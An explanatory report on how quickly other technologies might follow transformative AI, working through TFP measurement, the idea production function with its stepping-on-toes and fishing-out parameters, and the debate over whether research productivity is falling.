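# How soon other technologies could follow transformative AI, and how fast research would speed up

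## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Artificial intelligence may eventually do most of the work that scientists and engineers do now. Many people who write about that prospect also claim that other major technologies would follow soon afterwards. The usual examples are molecular manufacturing (building objects with control over individual molecules), brain emulation (running a particular person's brain as software, with memory and personality intact) and medicine that ends ageing. Some forecasters expect such things within a year or two of advanced AI, while others think they could still take many decades. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society differ mainly in their views on how technology develops over time, and much less in their views on AI itself. Their explanation also fits the dispute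 over how soon other technologies would follow.

### What the question is

Suppose AI that can replace human researchers already exists. How many years will then pass before somebody builds a working version of some other major technology?

How soon other technologies could follow transformative AI is a separate question from when that AI will arrive. Someone who expects it in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2070 can agree completely about what would happen in the ten years after it arrives.

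How fast AI itself would improve is a separate question from how soon other technologies would follow. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, splits the popular argument into two steps. The first is that once AI automates AI research, AI systems soon leave human experts far behind. The second is that enough of these systems would give the world nanotechnology and near-light-speed spacecraft a couple of years later. Epoch AI finds the first step quite plausible and complains that almost nobody has worked on the second. A nuclear weapon is much harder to develop than an axe, so how soon a technology arrives depends on its difficulty as well as on the ability of whoever develops it. AI might also become very good at AI research without being as good at research in other fields. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and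 colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts, where some participants thought it self-evident that AI good at AI research would be good at most other things. Others expected it to need costly new data, field by field, before it could do much in materials science or biomedicine.

The question covers how long a technology takes to develop, but not how long people then take to adopt it. A cure for a disease, for example, exists once doctors have shown that it works, even if most patients wait another decade to get it. Time spent on clinical trials counts, because nobody knows whether there is a cure until the trial is done, but the time hospitals take to decide whether to buy it does not.

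### The terms

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society are comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. A program that drafts a shopkeeper's letters is useful, but it isn't transformative, because it leaves the shop much as it was. The industrial revolution moved families off the farm and into factories and offices. To give an idea of the scale, *Total Factor Productivity* (Hulten, 2001) puts American output per person at about $765 on the eve of the American Revolution and $26,847 in 1997, in 1992 dollars.

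A bakery can illustrate the other terms. Suppose it employs two people whose only job is to develop better ways of making bread.

Research effort, written S in the formulas, is the amount of research work done in a year, counted in human researchers or their equivalent. The bakery's research effort is two. If it buys software that does as much of the thinking as one more developer would, its research effort rises to three. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, measures the AI part as the number of *remote* human researchers who would make the same contribution. A remote researcher can read, calculate, write code and send instructions, but cannot do physical work such as handling test tubes.

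Human parity in research is the point at which all AI systems together contribute as much research thinking as all human researchers. In the bakery example, parity comes when the software contributes as much as the two developers. Forethought counts roughly ten million working researchers worldwide, so AI at parity would add the thinking of another ten million. Because parity measures the total contribution, AI could reach it and still be unable to do some parts of research, just as the bakery's software might produce a thousand promising recipes but be unable to taste the bread. Forethought makes the stronger assumption that AI at parity could do almost all the thinking that research requires.

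AI was already making a large contribution to AI research by mid-2026. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) starts its forecasts from a median estimate that AI assistance doubles the speed of coding. It also draws on a private estimate of 1.7 times for AI research labour as a whole and on a survey inside Anthropic that averaged four times. If the multiplier is read as extra researchers, parity within a single field would correspond to a factor of about two.

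Research productivity is the rate of technological progress divided by the research effort that produced it. If the bakery's two developers improve its methods by 4% in a year, research productivity is 2% per developer. If it takes four developers to get the next 4% in a year, research productivity has halved, although the methods are improving as fast as before. So progress can keep its pace while research productivity falls, as long as research effort grows enough to make up for it.

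Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output per unit of combined labour and capital. If a bakery doubles its ovens and staff and bakes twice as many loaves, its TFP does not change. If it bakes 10% more loaves with the same ovens and staff because someone found a better way to schedule the dough, its TFP rises by 10%.

### Why economists use TFP, and what it misses

Technology has no natural unit. Nobody can add a jet engine to a vaccine and get a sum. Economists therefore measure technology indirectly, by a method that Robert Solow set out in 1957. It starts from an equation for the output of a whole economy:

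Q = A × F(K, L)

Here Q is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and so on), L is labour, and A is whatever makes the same capital and labour yield more. A is TFP. Nobody observes A directly, but its growth is what remains after one subtracts the contributions of the other two:

growth of A = growth of Q − s_K × growth of K − s_L × growth of L

The weights s_K and s_L are the shares of income that go to capital and to labour. They stand in for how much each input adds to output, which is a fair substitute only if markets pay each input what it contributes.

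For example, in Hulten's figures for American private business from 1948 to 1996, output grew by 3.4% a year, capital by 3.7% and labour by 1.4%. The published result implies a capital share of about 0.35. Capital then accounts for 0.35 × 3.7 = 1.3 percentage points of output growth and labour for 0.65 × 1.4 = 0.9 points. The remaining 1.2 points are TFP growth.

The calculation is attractive because it needs only prices and quantities, which statisticians have long collected, and it gives one number for the whole economy. But that number is a remainder, which the economist Moses Abramovitz called a "measure of our ignorance".

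Some of the remainder is not technology. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, lists better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources between uses among the sources of American TFP growth. Equitable Growth's *Looking for the roots of total factor productivity growth* describes how the economist Charles Jones separates the stock of knowledge from a second factor, M, which can stand for "misallocation". For example, when employers discriminated less against women and black workers in higher-level jobs, the American economy grew faster, and that extra growth required no new technology.

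Measured TFP growth also leaves out much technological progress, because price statistics often miss improvements in product quality. The economist William Nordhaus concluded from the history of lighting that official data "miss the most important technological revolutions in economic history". In 1996 a US government commission estimated that missed quality improvements made measured inflation too high by 0.6 percentage points a year. Correcting for this would raise measured TFP growth from 1.2% a year to 1.8%. Hulten is wary of applying the correction too far into the past, since a bias of that size in every year since 1774 would imply that colonial Americans lived on $202 a year.

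Another problem is that the Bureau counts research and development as a capital asset, so progress that companies pay for through their research budgets tends to be counted under K. A then includes mainly the improvements that cost the user nothing, such as an idea borrowed from somebody else.

TFP growth can differ greatly from the technological change people see around them, as it did with computers. In American private business, it fell from 2.1% a year in 1948–1973 to 0.3% in 1973–1996, while computers were spreading through offices. Solow wrote in 1987 that the computer age could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Researchers later found that some of the missing effect appeared in the late 1990s.

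For this question, the worst limitation of TFP is that it is an average. Epoch AI points out that if AI raised world output a hundredfold, nobody could work out from the GDP figure whether people would be able to upload their brains. The same is true of a TFP figure. TFP can serve as a rough gauge of how fast technology as a whole is moving, but estimating when any one technology will arrive requires separate evidence about that technology.

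### The claim from Good to MacAskill and Moorhouse

The idea of runaway technological progress is older than the computer. Fisher and Severini recount how the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. This did not happen, and Adams had no mechanism that would keep the trend going.

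In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and so on. Good concluded that such a machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to explain to people how they could control it. According to the timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), Good had already written six years earlier that people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. The 1965 argument is hard to fault as an argument about design, but it leaves out building and testing the designs, which most of the later disagreement is about.

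In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, quoted Good's passage and used an analogy with evolution to argue that progress would speed up. Natural selection tests every change in the real world, whereas humans can simulate changes in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a mind that ran such simulations much faster still would bring a similar jump in speed, and that developments people had expected to take a million years would probably arrive within the next century. This argument is weak where knowledge is missing, because a simulation is only as accurate as the knowledge that goes into it. For example, a chemist who does not know what a new drug does to the liver cannot find out by imagining it faster.

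In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He argues that it would be better at research than any human, and possibly better than all humans together, so it would probably develop "speedily" any technology that people can now foresee. He does not say how many years "speedily" means. His list of technologies includes self-reproducing space probes, the elimination of ageing and disease, brain uploading and the revival of people frozen after death. He presents most of the list as applications of one item on it, mature molecular manufacturing. If that technology came late or proved impossible, each of those applications would have to be developed another way.

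Holden Karnofsky's argument in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) requires only AI systems that can between them automate all the human activities that speed up science and technology, not a superintelligence or even a fully general intelligence. He calls this PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". The argument depends more on the number of minds than on their brilliance. Innovation has always relied on a limited, slowly growing supply of human minds, whereas software can copy itself. More systems would produce more ideas, including ideas for making more systems.

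In their 2025 paper for Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse say AI would more likely than not bring about "a century in a decade", meaning that technology would advance as far in ten years as it would in a hundred at the recent rate.

### Two positions

On one view, research labour is the main constraint on progress, which would speed up greatly once AI removed it. Forethought argues that the supply of skilled researchers has driven and limited technological progress in the past. Total research effort now grows by less than 5% a year, while the cognitive work that AI systems can do grows hundreds of times faster. Once AI research effort matched human effort, the total would therefore grow at something like AI's pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that experiments, lab equipment and drug trials would slow things down. They reply that overall progress is an average, so advances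 in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could keep it high even if medicine stood still, and that laboratories with millions of years' worth of thinking to draw on would choose their experiments far better. The second reply seems stronger, because a high average is compatible with slow progress on a particular goal, such as stopping ageing.

On the other view, constraints other than labour dominate, and the speed-up would be modest. Experiments often have to run one after another, because the result of one determines the design of the next, and extra researchers can do little while they wait. An essential task that improves slowly, known as a weak link, can also hold back the rest of the research. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, reports that economists remain sceptical of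 explosive growth, but objects that most of their models treat AI only as a complement to human workers and never as a substitute for them. This objection is stronger against the models than against the claim that experiments must run in sequence, as an example from the economist Phil Trammell shows. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. With today's tools, no number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test the improvements, probably several times over. Trammell still expects automated research to accelerate innovation greatly in many fields, because this limit is not fixed. For example, an accurate enough simulator of the production line would let the engineers test many changes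 at once.

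## How research effort turns into new technology

Both sides of the dispute expect more research effort to bring faster progress. They disagree about how much faster it would be, and about how long the gain would last. Economists handle both questions with one equation, the idea production function, which gives the rate of technological progress from research effort and the existing level of technology:

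growth of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Forethought bases its forecast of a century in a decade on this equation.

As before, A is the level of technology, measured by TFP, and S is research effort. The constant α (alpha) only sets the scale, and it cancels out when we compare two growth rates.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures "stepping on toes", the loss in output per researcher when more researchers work at the same time. One cause is duplicated work, as when lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on 14 February 1876. If λ is 1, there is no such loss, and doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed at which technology grows. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number makes technology grow only about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.75), and multiplying it by a hundred makes technology grow about 32 times as fast.

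The exponent β (beta) represents fishing out, where further progress takes more effort as technology advances. In 1610 Galileo discovered four moons of Jupiter with a small homemade telescope. Finding another one today takes a giant observatory, because astronomers have already found every moon that a small telescope can show. If β is 2.4 and technology becomes twice as advanced, the same research effort yields less than a fifth of the previous growth rate (2^−2.4 is 0.19).

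Because β applies to percentage growth, fishing out can slow the growth rate without shrinking the absolute gains from research. Suppose β is 0.5 and technology becomes four times as advanced. The percentage growth rate halves, but it applies to a level of technology four times as high, so the absolute gain doubles. Absolute gains shrink only when β is above 1.

### Whether a fixed number of researchers can sustain growth

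In economist Paul Romer's 1990 model, β is zero and λ is 1, so the growth rate of A is α × S. If a thousand researchers improve technology by 1% this year, the same number will improve it by 1% every year for ever. This is a strong assumption, since 1% of a more advanced technology is a bigger step. Romer's justification was that an engineer today can use everything that earlier engineers worked out. Bloom, Jones and colleagues point out in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017) that, under this assumption, a subsidy that permanently increased the number of researchers would permanently raise the growth rate.

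Charles Jones objected in 1995 that the number of researchers had risen enormously while growth had not sped up. Several economists then defended the assumption by suggesting that a larger economy has more products, so the number of researchers working on each product stays about the same. Research productivity could then be constant for each product, even though it seems to fall for the economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues tested this by looking at individual products, such as computer chips and crops, and found that research productivity was falling there too.

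Jones's own model is semi-endogenous, meaning that lasting technological progress requires growing research effort. Samuel Kortum published another semi-endogenous model in 1997, and Paul Segerstrom published a third in 1998. β is above zero in all three, but for different reasons. Jones lets the productivity of research depend on how much people already know, and treats whether that knowledge helps or hinders research as an empirical question. Segerstrom assumes that a product gets harder to improve with each improvement.

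Kortum treats research as a search in which a new technique is useful only if it beats the best one so far, which leads to fishing out. In a simple case where researchers try techniques at random, the chance that the next one beats all the others is one in eleven after ten attempts and one in 1,001 after a thousand. Researchers who make the same number of attempts every year will therefore find improvements less and less often. To keep finding them at the same pace, they have to make more attempts each year than the last.

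The evidence favours the semi-endogenous models, at least for the past century. These models also imply that, without AI, technological progress must eventually slow towards zero if the population stops growing, because the number of human researchers cannot outgrow the population for ever.

### The steady state

The equation also gives the growth rate that an economy settles into when research effort grows steadily. If growth of A is constant, the right-hand side of the equation must be constant too. But S^λ is rising, at λ times the growth rate of S, while A^(−β) is falling, at β times the growth rate of A. These changes have to cancel:

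λ × growth of S = β × growth of A

growth of A = λ × growth of S / β

Forethought uses a λ of 0.75, a β of 2.4 and research effort that grows by 4% a year, so technology advances by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. Each year, 4% more researchers do about 3% more useful work, but the 1.25% advance in technology makes further progress about 3% harder, so the growth rate stays the same.

The economy also returns to this rate after a disturbance. If technology grows faster than 1.25% a year for a while, progress becomes harder more quickly than new researchers can offset, and growth slows again.

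In the steady state, the growth rate of technology depends on how fast research effort grows, not on its amount. A world with a hundred million researchers would have better technology than one with ten million, but in the long run its technology would improve no faster unless its research effort also grew faster. To keep technology growing at ten times the ordinary rate, research effort would have to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%.

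### A tenfold jump, worked through

Suppose AI raises research effort tenfold overnight, and effort then stays constant for ten years. Until that night, technology was growing by 1.25% a year. (The arithmetic in this example, and in the tables that follow, is the text's own.)

Technology is no more advanced right after the jump than just before it, so only the change in S affects the growth rate. Growth rises by a factor of 10^0.75, or about 5.6, to 7.0% a year.

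Fishing out then begins to slow it down. While S is constant, each 1% rise in A cuts the growth rate by about 2.4% of its value. Adding up these small cuts gives the growth rate after t years:

growth of A = 7.03% / (1 + 2.4 × 0.0703 × t)

After one year growth is down to 6.0%. After ten years the bracket equals 2.69, and growth is 2.6%.

The same bracket gives the total progress over the decade. The natural logarithm of A rises by ln(2.69) / 2.4, or 0.412, making technology 51% more advanced. At the ordinary rate the logarithm rises by 0.0125 a year, so the same progress would have taken 0.412 / 0.0125, or about 33, years.

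So ten times the research effort yields 33 years of ordinary progress in the first decade, rather than 100, and only 16 in the second. After about 27 years, growth is back at 1.25% a year and still falling, even with ten times as many researchers as before the jump.

The result is very different if research effort keeps growing. Suppose it grows by 26% a year instead of jumping, reaching ten times its original amount after ten years and a hundred times after twenty.

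| Years since the start | Growth of A after a one-off tenfold jump | Ordinary progress so far | Growth of A when effort grows 26% a year | Ordinary progress so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0% | 0 years | 1.25% | 0 years |
| 5 | 3.8% | 20 years | 2.4% | 7 years |
| 10 | 2.6% | 33 years | 3.9% | 20 years |
| 20 | 1.6% | 49 years | 6.3% | 61 years |

The jump in research effort brings more progress in the first decade, but its effect fades, while steady growth in effort speeds up technological improvement until it approaches a new steady rate of about 7% a year. For AI forecasts, the growth of AI research effort after human parity therefore matters more than parity itself. Parity alone would only double research effort, a much smaller jump than the one in the example.

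The result also depends on the growth model. If β were zero, as Romer assumed, growth after the tenfold jump would stay at 7.0%, and every decade would bring 56 years of ordinary progress. The models give nearly the same result in the first year, but by the second decade they differ by a factor of more than three.

### Why λ is hard to measure

The usual value of 0.75 for λ is more a convention than a measurement. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main calculations, use 0.75 as a check, and say that economists have reached no consensus on its value. The economist Michael Kremer considered values above 1, because researchers can help one another as well as get in one another's way. Forethought takes 0.75 from Bloom and colleagues, and cites work by Charles Jones and John Williams as some evidence that λ is above 0.5.

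It is hard to estimate λ and β separately because research effort and technology have both risen fairly steadily for a long time. If research productivity falls in such a period, researchers could be crowding one another, or the remaining ideas could be harder to find. The historical record mainly reveals the ratio of λ to β, because the steady state depends only on that ratio. An economist who assumes more crowding therefore has to assume less fishing out. Forethought reports that the estimate of β falls from 3.1 to 2.4 when λ goes from 1 to 0.75.

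For ordinary growth it makes little difference which pair of values is right, but for a sudden jump it does. Each pair in this table gives exactly 1.25% a year when research effort grows by 4%:

| λ | β | Growth of A right after a tenfold jump | Ordinary progress in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 4.0% | 25 years |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 7.0% | 33 years |
| 1 | 3.2 | 12.5% | 40 years |

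A sudden jump in research effort would make it possible to separate λ from β, because the immediate response would reveal λ and the later slowdown would reveal β. But large sudden jumps are rare, research takes years to affect productivity, and TFP moves up and down for many other reasons in the meantime.

The value of λ may also differ between the short run and the long run. Bloom and colleagues suggest that duplication would be a bigger problem if a country tried to double its research within a year than if it expanded gradually. AI could add research effort much faster than universities ever have, so a λ that fits the past century might be too high for the first few years of automated research. People also disagree about whether any fixed λ could hold if effort rose a millionfold.

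### Falling ability among researchers

When a profession grows, its new members may be less able than its existing ones. This would lower output per researcher even if nobody duplicated work and ideas were as easy to find as before. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) try to measure this effect in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*.

The number of researchers in the United States rose about sixfold between 1960 and 2017, while the share of workers with a college degree rose from about 10% to 37%. If most of the people best suited to college were already going in 1960, colleges must have expanded by admitting people who were less suited to it, some of whom became researchers.

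Ekerdt and Wu infer the ability of researchers since 1960 from pay, because nobody has tested every researcher. Researchers who moved to other graduate jobs earned about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the edge of the profession are less able than its average member. Pay among researchers and other graduates also became more unequal as colleges expanded, as one would expect if colleges were admitting a wider range of people. From these patterns, Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of researchers fell by 49%. Their July 2026 update, which runs to 2021, puts the fall at 52.6%.

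Six times as many researchers with half the average ability provide only about three times the research effort. Adjusting for ability therefore halves the decline in research productivity that earlier work documented.

The estimate depends on the assumption that pay became more unequal only because abilities did. If pay became more unequal for other reasons, such as employers paying more for the same talent, ability may have fallen by less. An independent study gives Ekerdt and Wu some support. Their model implies that graduates' pay advantage would have been about 32% higher without the fall in ability, and the study put the figure at around 30%. Patents are weaker evidence. Inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s received roughly 40% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, but Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that this could reflect less experience instead of less ability.

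Bloom and colleagues thought their measure already accounted for differences in ability, because it is based on spending, and less able researchers earn less. But they divide that spending by the average pay of graduates, which Ekerdt and Wu show undoes the correction. If a laboratory replaces ten researchers paid $100,000 each with twenty who are half as able and paid $50,000 each, it still spends $1 million and gets the same amount of research. But dividing that spending by the new average salary makes research effort appear to have doubled.

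Forethought takes the finding to mean that about half of the apparent stepping on toes is due to falling average ability among researchers. The millionth copy of an AI system is as able as the first, so Forethought concludes that λ would be closer to 1 for AI than for people, and that its own forecast is too low. This reading is loose, because Ekerdt and Wu treat falling ability as separate from stepping on toes. Falling ability depends on researchers' share of the workforce and would stop once that share stopped rising, whereas stepping on toes depends on the number of researchers. In Ekerdt and Wu's calculations, correcting for falling ability lowers β from 1.72 to 0.93 if TFP grows by 1.5% a year, while λ stays at 1.

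Forethought's broader point still holds, because a lower β also makes additional effort more valuable. With Ekerdt and Wu's figures, a tenfold jump in equally able researchers would produce about 63 years of ordinary progress in a decade, compared with 49 years without their correction (again, this report's own calculation). But copies of one AI system might also be more likely than different people to have the same idea or make the same mistake, which would lower λ by an unknown amount.

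### Equipment as a second input

The equation's only input is research effort, but astronomers also need telescopes and chemists need laboratories. In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) add research equipment as a separate input and estimate the expanded equation for the United States from 1968 to 2019. They find an elasticity of substitution between researchers and equipment of 0.7 to 0.8. Since this is below one, neither can fully replace the other. If a country kept adding researchers but never bought more equipment, its output of ideas would eventually reach a limit.

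Growiec and colleagues conclude that researchers need better and better equipment to find ideas, and that the supply has not kept up. They do not think ideas themselves have become harder to find. Modern astronomers, for example, would be held back more by a shortage of giant observatories than by a shortage of moons to discover. Growiec and colleagues disagree with Bloom and colleagues partly because they count patent applications instead of measuring TFP growth. Patent applications per researcher have risen by about 1% a year, but this may just be because companies have become keener to patent what they invent. That is less of a worry because Growiec and colleagues get broadly similar results with breakthrough patents and with an adjusted measure of TFP.

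If they are right, a β estimated from researchers alone partly reflects missing equipment. There would then be more ideas left to find than the estimate suggests, but AI could speed up research much less by thinking alone than in the tenfold example, because someone would also have to build equipment such as observatories.

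## Whether research is becoming less productive

Forethought's value for β derives from work by Bloom and colleagues, who found that American research has expanded enormously since the 1930s without making technology advance any faster. They concluded that ideas are getting harder to find. Since 2025, several economists have replied that ideas are as easy to find as ever, and that the problem is what happens to them after they are found. Who is right partly determines how much a large number of AI researchers could achieve.

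### Measuring effort and progress

An estimate of research productivity requires a measure of research effort and a measure of progress. To measure effort, Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the average income of American men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of these graduates the money could have hired. A laboratory that spends $10 million in a year when their average income is $50,000 counts as 200 researchers, whether it spends the money on salaries or equipment.

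They divide research spending by wages instead of consumer prices because wages rise as technology improves. Suppose a country employs the same thousand researchers for fifty years, technology grows at a constant rate, and real wages triple, so real research spending also triples. Adjusting spending for consumer prices would show research productivity falling by two-thirds, even though the same number of researchers kept up the same rate of progress. Dividing by wages correctly shows that research productivity stayed constant.

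The measure of progress is TFP growth for the whole economy, the number of transistors on a chip for computing, yield per acre for crops, and new drugs or years of life saved for medicine. For individual firms, it is mainly growth in sales, stock-market value or employment.

### What Bloom and colleagues found

The table gives results from the 2017 draft. The medical cases have no β, because their output is not a percentage growth rate.

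| Case | Period | Research effort multiplied by | Research productivity divided by | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 | 0.2 |
| Corn seed | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 | 7.2 |
| Soybean seed | 1969–2009 | 23 | 19 | 6.3 |
| Cotton seed | 1969–2009 | 11 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Wheat seed | 1969–2009 | 6 | 12 | 6.8 |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9 | 5 | – |
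| Heart disease (clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | 24 | 25 | – |
| Firms (by sales) | three decades | 4 | 9 | 1.1 |

For the economy as a whole, research productivity fell by more than 5% a year, halving about every 13 years. Most of the fall comes from the growth in research effort, which rose 23-fold. Even if total factor productivity (TFP) had grown at a constant rate, that rise would have cut research productivity by a factor of 23. Slower TFP growth cut it further, by a factor of less than two.

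The chip industry has doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years since 1971, a pattern known as Moore's law. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues got this estimate by adding up the research of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers. They had to decide how much of it to count as chip research, and other reasonable choices give a factor between 8 and 26.

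The other cases are less uniform. The crop figures in the table cover only research on breeding and genetic modification. Including research on pesticides and other crop protection makes the declines smaller, and research productivity for cotton then rises by 1.3% a year. In medicine, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, and just over one in 2006. But the figure had risen in the decade before 1985, so research productivity in a field can rise before it falls.

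The evidence from firms is the weakest, because sales rise for many reasons besides research and the main sample leaves out any decade in which a firm shrank. When Bloom and colleagues included those firms and treated them as growing by 1% a year, research productivity still fell by a factor of about eight over three decades.

### From these results to β

β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which technology advances. Chip research productivity fell by about 7% a year while chip density grew by 35%, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. In the whole economy, research productivity fell by about 5% a year while TFP grew by only about 1.5%, so β is above 3. Although research productivity fell faster for chips, chips show far less fishing out, because density rose about three-millionfold in the meantime. With such differences between fields, the economy-wide β is a poor guide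 to any one of them, AI software included.

The version published in 2020 implies a slightly lower β than the draft. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, puts the 2020 version's ratio of λ to β at about 0.32, so β is about 3.1 if λ is 1.

The value of 2.4 for β assumes that λ is 0.75. Effort grew by 4.3% a year and research productivity fell by 5.1% a year. The difference of 0.8 points is the slowdown in TFP growth. With that λ, 4.3% more effort each year yields only 3.2% more useful work, so research productivity falls by 3.2 + 0.8, or 4.0% a year, instead of 5.1%. β shrinks in the same proportion, from 3.1 to about 2.4.

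*Estimating Idea Production* objects that these figures take the formula for granted. They assume that more research noticeably speeds up progress, which the data of Bloom and colleagues don't show. If extra researchers added nothing, λ would be zero, and steady growth despite rising effort would imply no fishing out. This is a fair point about the statistics, but it's hard to believe that most of the extra research of the past century was useless. If extra researchers do add nothing, adding AI researchers wouldn't speed up progress either.

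### Instruments and computers

Growiec and colleagues treat equipment as a separate input and attribute much of the apparent decline in research productivity to a shortage of it. Bloom and colleagues' spending figures for chips, crops and the economy include equipment, but they convert that spending into an equivalent number of researchers at the going wage.

This measure can mislead when wages and equipment prices change at different rates. A laboratory might employ ten researchers at $50,000 each and spend $500,000 a year on instruments. Its total spending is $1 million, so it counts as 20 researchers. If wages double and instrument prices stay the same, it spends $1.5 million and counts as only 15, although it has the same people and instruments. Where equipment has become cheaper relative to wages, as computers have, the measure therefore understates both the growth in research effort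 and the fall in research productivity.

A shortage of essential equipment causes the opposite error. If the laboratory hires ten more people and they all queue for the same microscope, measured effort rises but discoveries do not, which looks just like fishing out.

### Counting patents

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) raises the more basic objection that Bloom and colleagues infer that ideas are scarce when growth fails to keep up with research, without observing ideas directly. The same pattern would appear if researchers had plenty of ideas but something stopped those ideas from producing growth.

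To separate the two steps, Fort and colleagues linked US patents to Census Bureau records covering nearly all private American firms with employees over 45 years. They first found the same puzzle in their data, where research spending roughly tripled after 1977 while growth in sales per worker stayed flat.

They also find that patents per dollar of research spending, after inflation, rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Among publicly traded firms, the group that Bloom and colleagues studied, patents per dollar fell. The results differ partly because invention has shifted away from manufacturers, which received more than 70% of patents in the 1970s but only 30% in the 2010s.

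Fort and colleagues also find that when a firm raised its research spending by 10% in the late 1970s, it received about 2.5% more patents. By 2012–2016, the same increase came with about 4.6% more. These are correlations, and a firm with a promising idea may both raise its budget and file more patents. But that alone would not explain why the correlation grew stronger.

In their last test of this step, Fort and colleagues examine whether firms' patenting has declined after accounting for how much research they do. They find a clear long-run decline in only 2 of 18 versions of the test. This result is only partly reassuring, because one of those two versions uses the most obvious pair of measures, patents granted and research spending. Fort and colleagues accept that this version gives some support to the view that patents are getting harder to obtain.

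To study the step from ideas to growth, Fort and colleagues compare growth in a firm's stock of patents with growth in its sales per worker. In 1977–1982, a firm whose patent stock grew 10 percentage points faster had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. By 2012–2017, the figure was 3.7 points. But the part of growth that all patenting firms share, whatever their patents, declined. This might be because firms learn less from one another's ideas than they used to, but Fort and colleagues do not test this.

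### Whether patents measure ideas

Patents are an imperfect count of ideas because many firms keep inventions secret and patents differ greatly in importance. Fort and colleagues concede that unpatented ideas might matter more for growth and might be getting scarcer. To account for differences in importance, they also count "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, and citations from other firms' patents. An essay in the magazine Asterisk, which drew on a 2025 version of the study, reported three times as many breakthroughs per research dollar as in 1977. In the 2026 version, breakthroughs per dollar surged during the computer and internet boom and then dropped steeply, though they ended above their starting level.

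A larger difficulty is that a steady supply of patents need not produce steady percentage growth. A firm with 100 patents has to add 10 to increase its stock by 10%, while a firm with 1,000 has to add 100. Fort and colleagues found that growth in sales is associated with *percentage* growth in the stock. As the stock gets larger, the same growth in sales therefore takes more new patents and, if research yields a constant number of patents per dollar, more research.

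So their findings seem compatible with a moderate amount of fishing out. If each patent adds a fixed amount to technology, patents per unit of research fall only when β is above 1. A flat or rising ratio is therefore evidence against Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 3.1, but not against a β of, say, 0.7. Ekerdt and Wu's estimate of 0.93, which corrects for the falling ability of researchers, would also fit. But if each patent improves technology by a fixed *percentage*, as some economists have supposed, the same evidence implies no fishing out. Fort and colleagues add that the total American patent stock has grown faster over the period, though its growth rate has varied a lot over the past century.

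Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a given percentage, and say that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy's review of their study and related ones, also describes the finding as a rise in the research effort needed for each technological improvement. On that narrower claim, Fort and colleagues find the same puzzle in their own data.

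### Rising returns in manufacturing

*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) uses Census Bureau data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 to estimate how much a firm's revenue rises when it has more accumulated research but the same labour, machinery and materials. It finds that the return on an extra dollar of accumulated research has doubled since the 1970s, whether the paper assumes that this knowledge loses 10% or 30% of its value each year.

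A doubling is odd, because firms ought to respond to high returns by doing more research until the returns come down. In the model that Ando and colleagues use, a firm stops expanding when

return on the last dollar of research = cost of research × (interest rate + obsolescence rate)

The obsolescence rate is the share of a firm's knowledge that loses commercial value each year. For example, if a unit of research costs one dollar, the interest rate is 5% and obsolescence is 15%, the last unit has to bring in 20 cents a year. If firms now stop adding research when the last unit brings in 40 cents, then the cost of research, the interest rate or obsolescence must have risen. Interest rates and the after-tax cost of research have fallen, so Ando and colleagues conclude that obsolescence has risen. In the example, it would have to go from 15% to at least 35%.

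Ando and colleagues attribute the rise to competition. VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program released in 1979, soon faced more than 18 rivals. In 1983 Lotus released a better spreadsheet that took over the market, and much of what VisiCalc's makers had learned lost its commercial value. They also find that firms do less research when their rivals do more, and infer that this kind of rivalry has intensified sharply since 1990.

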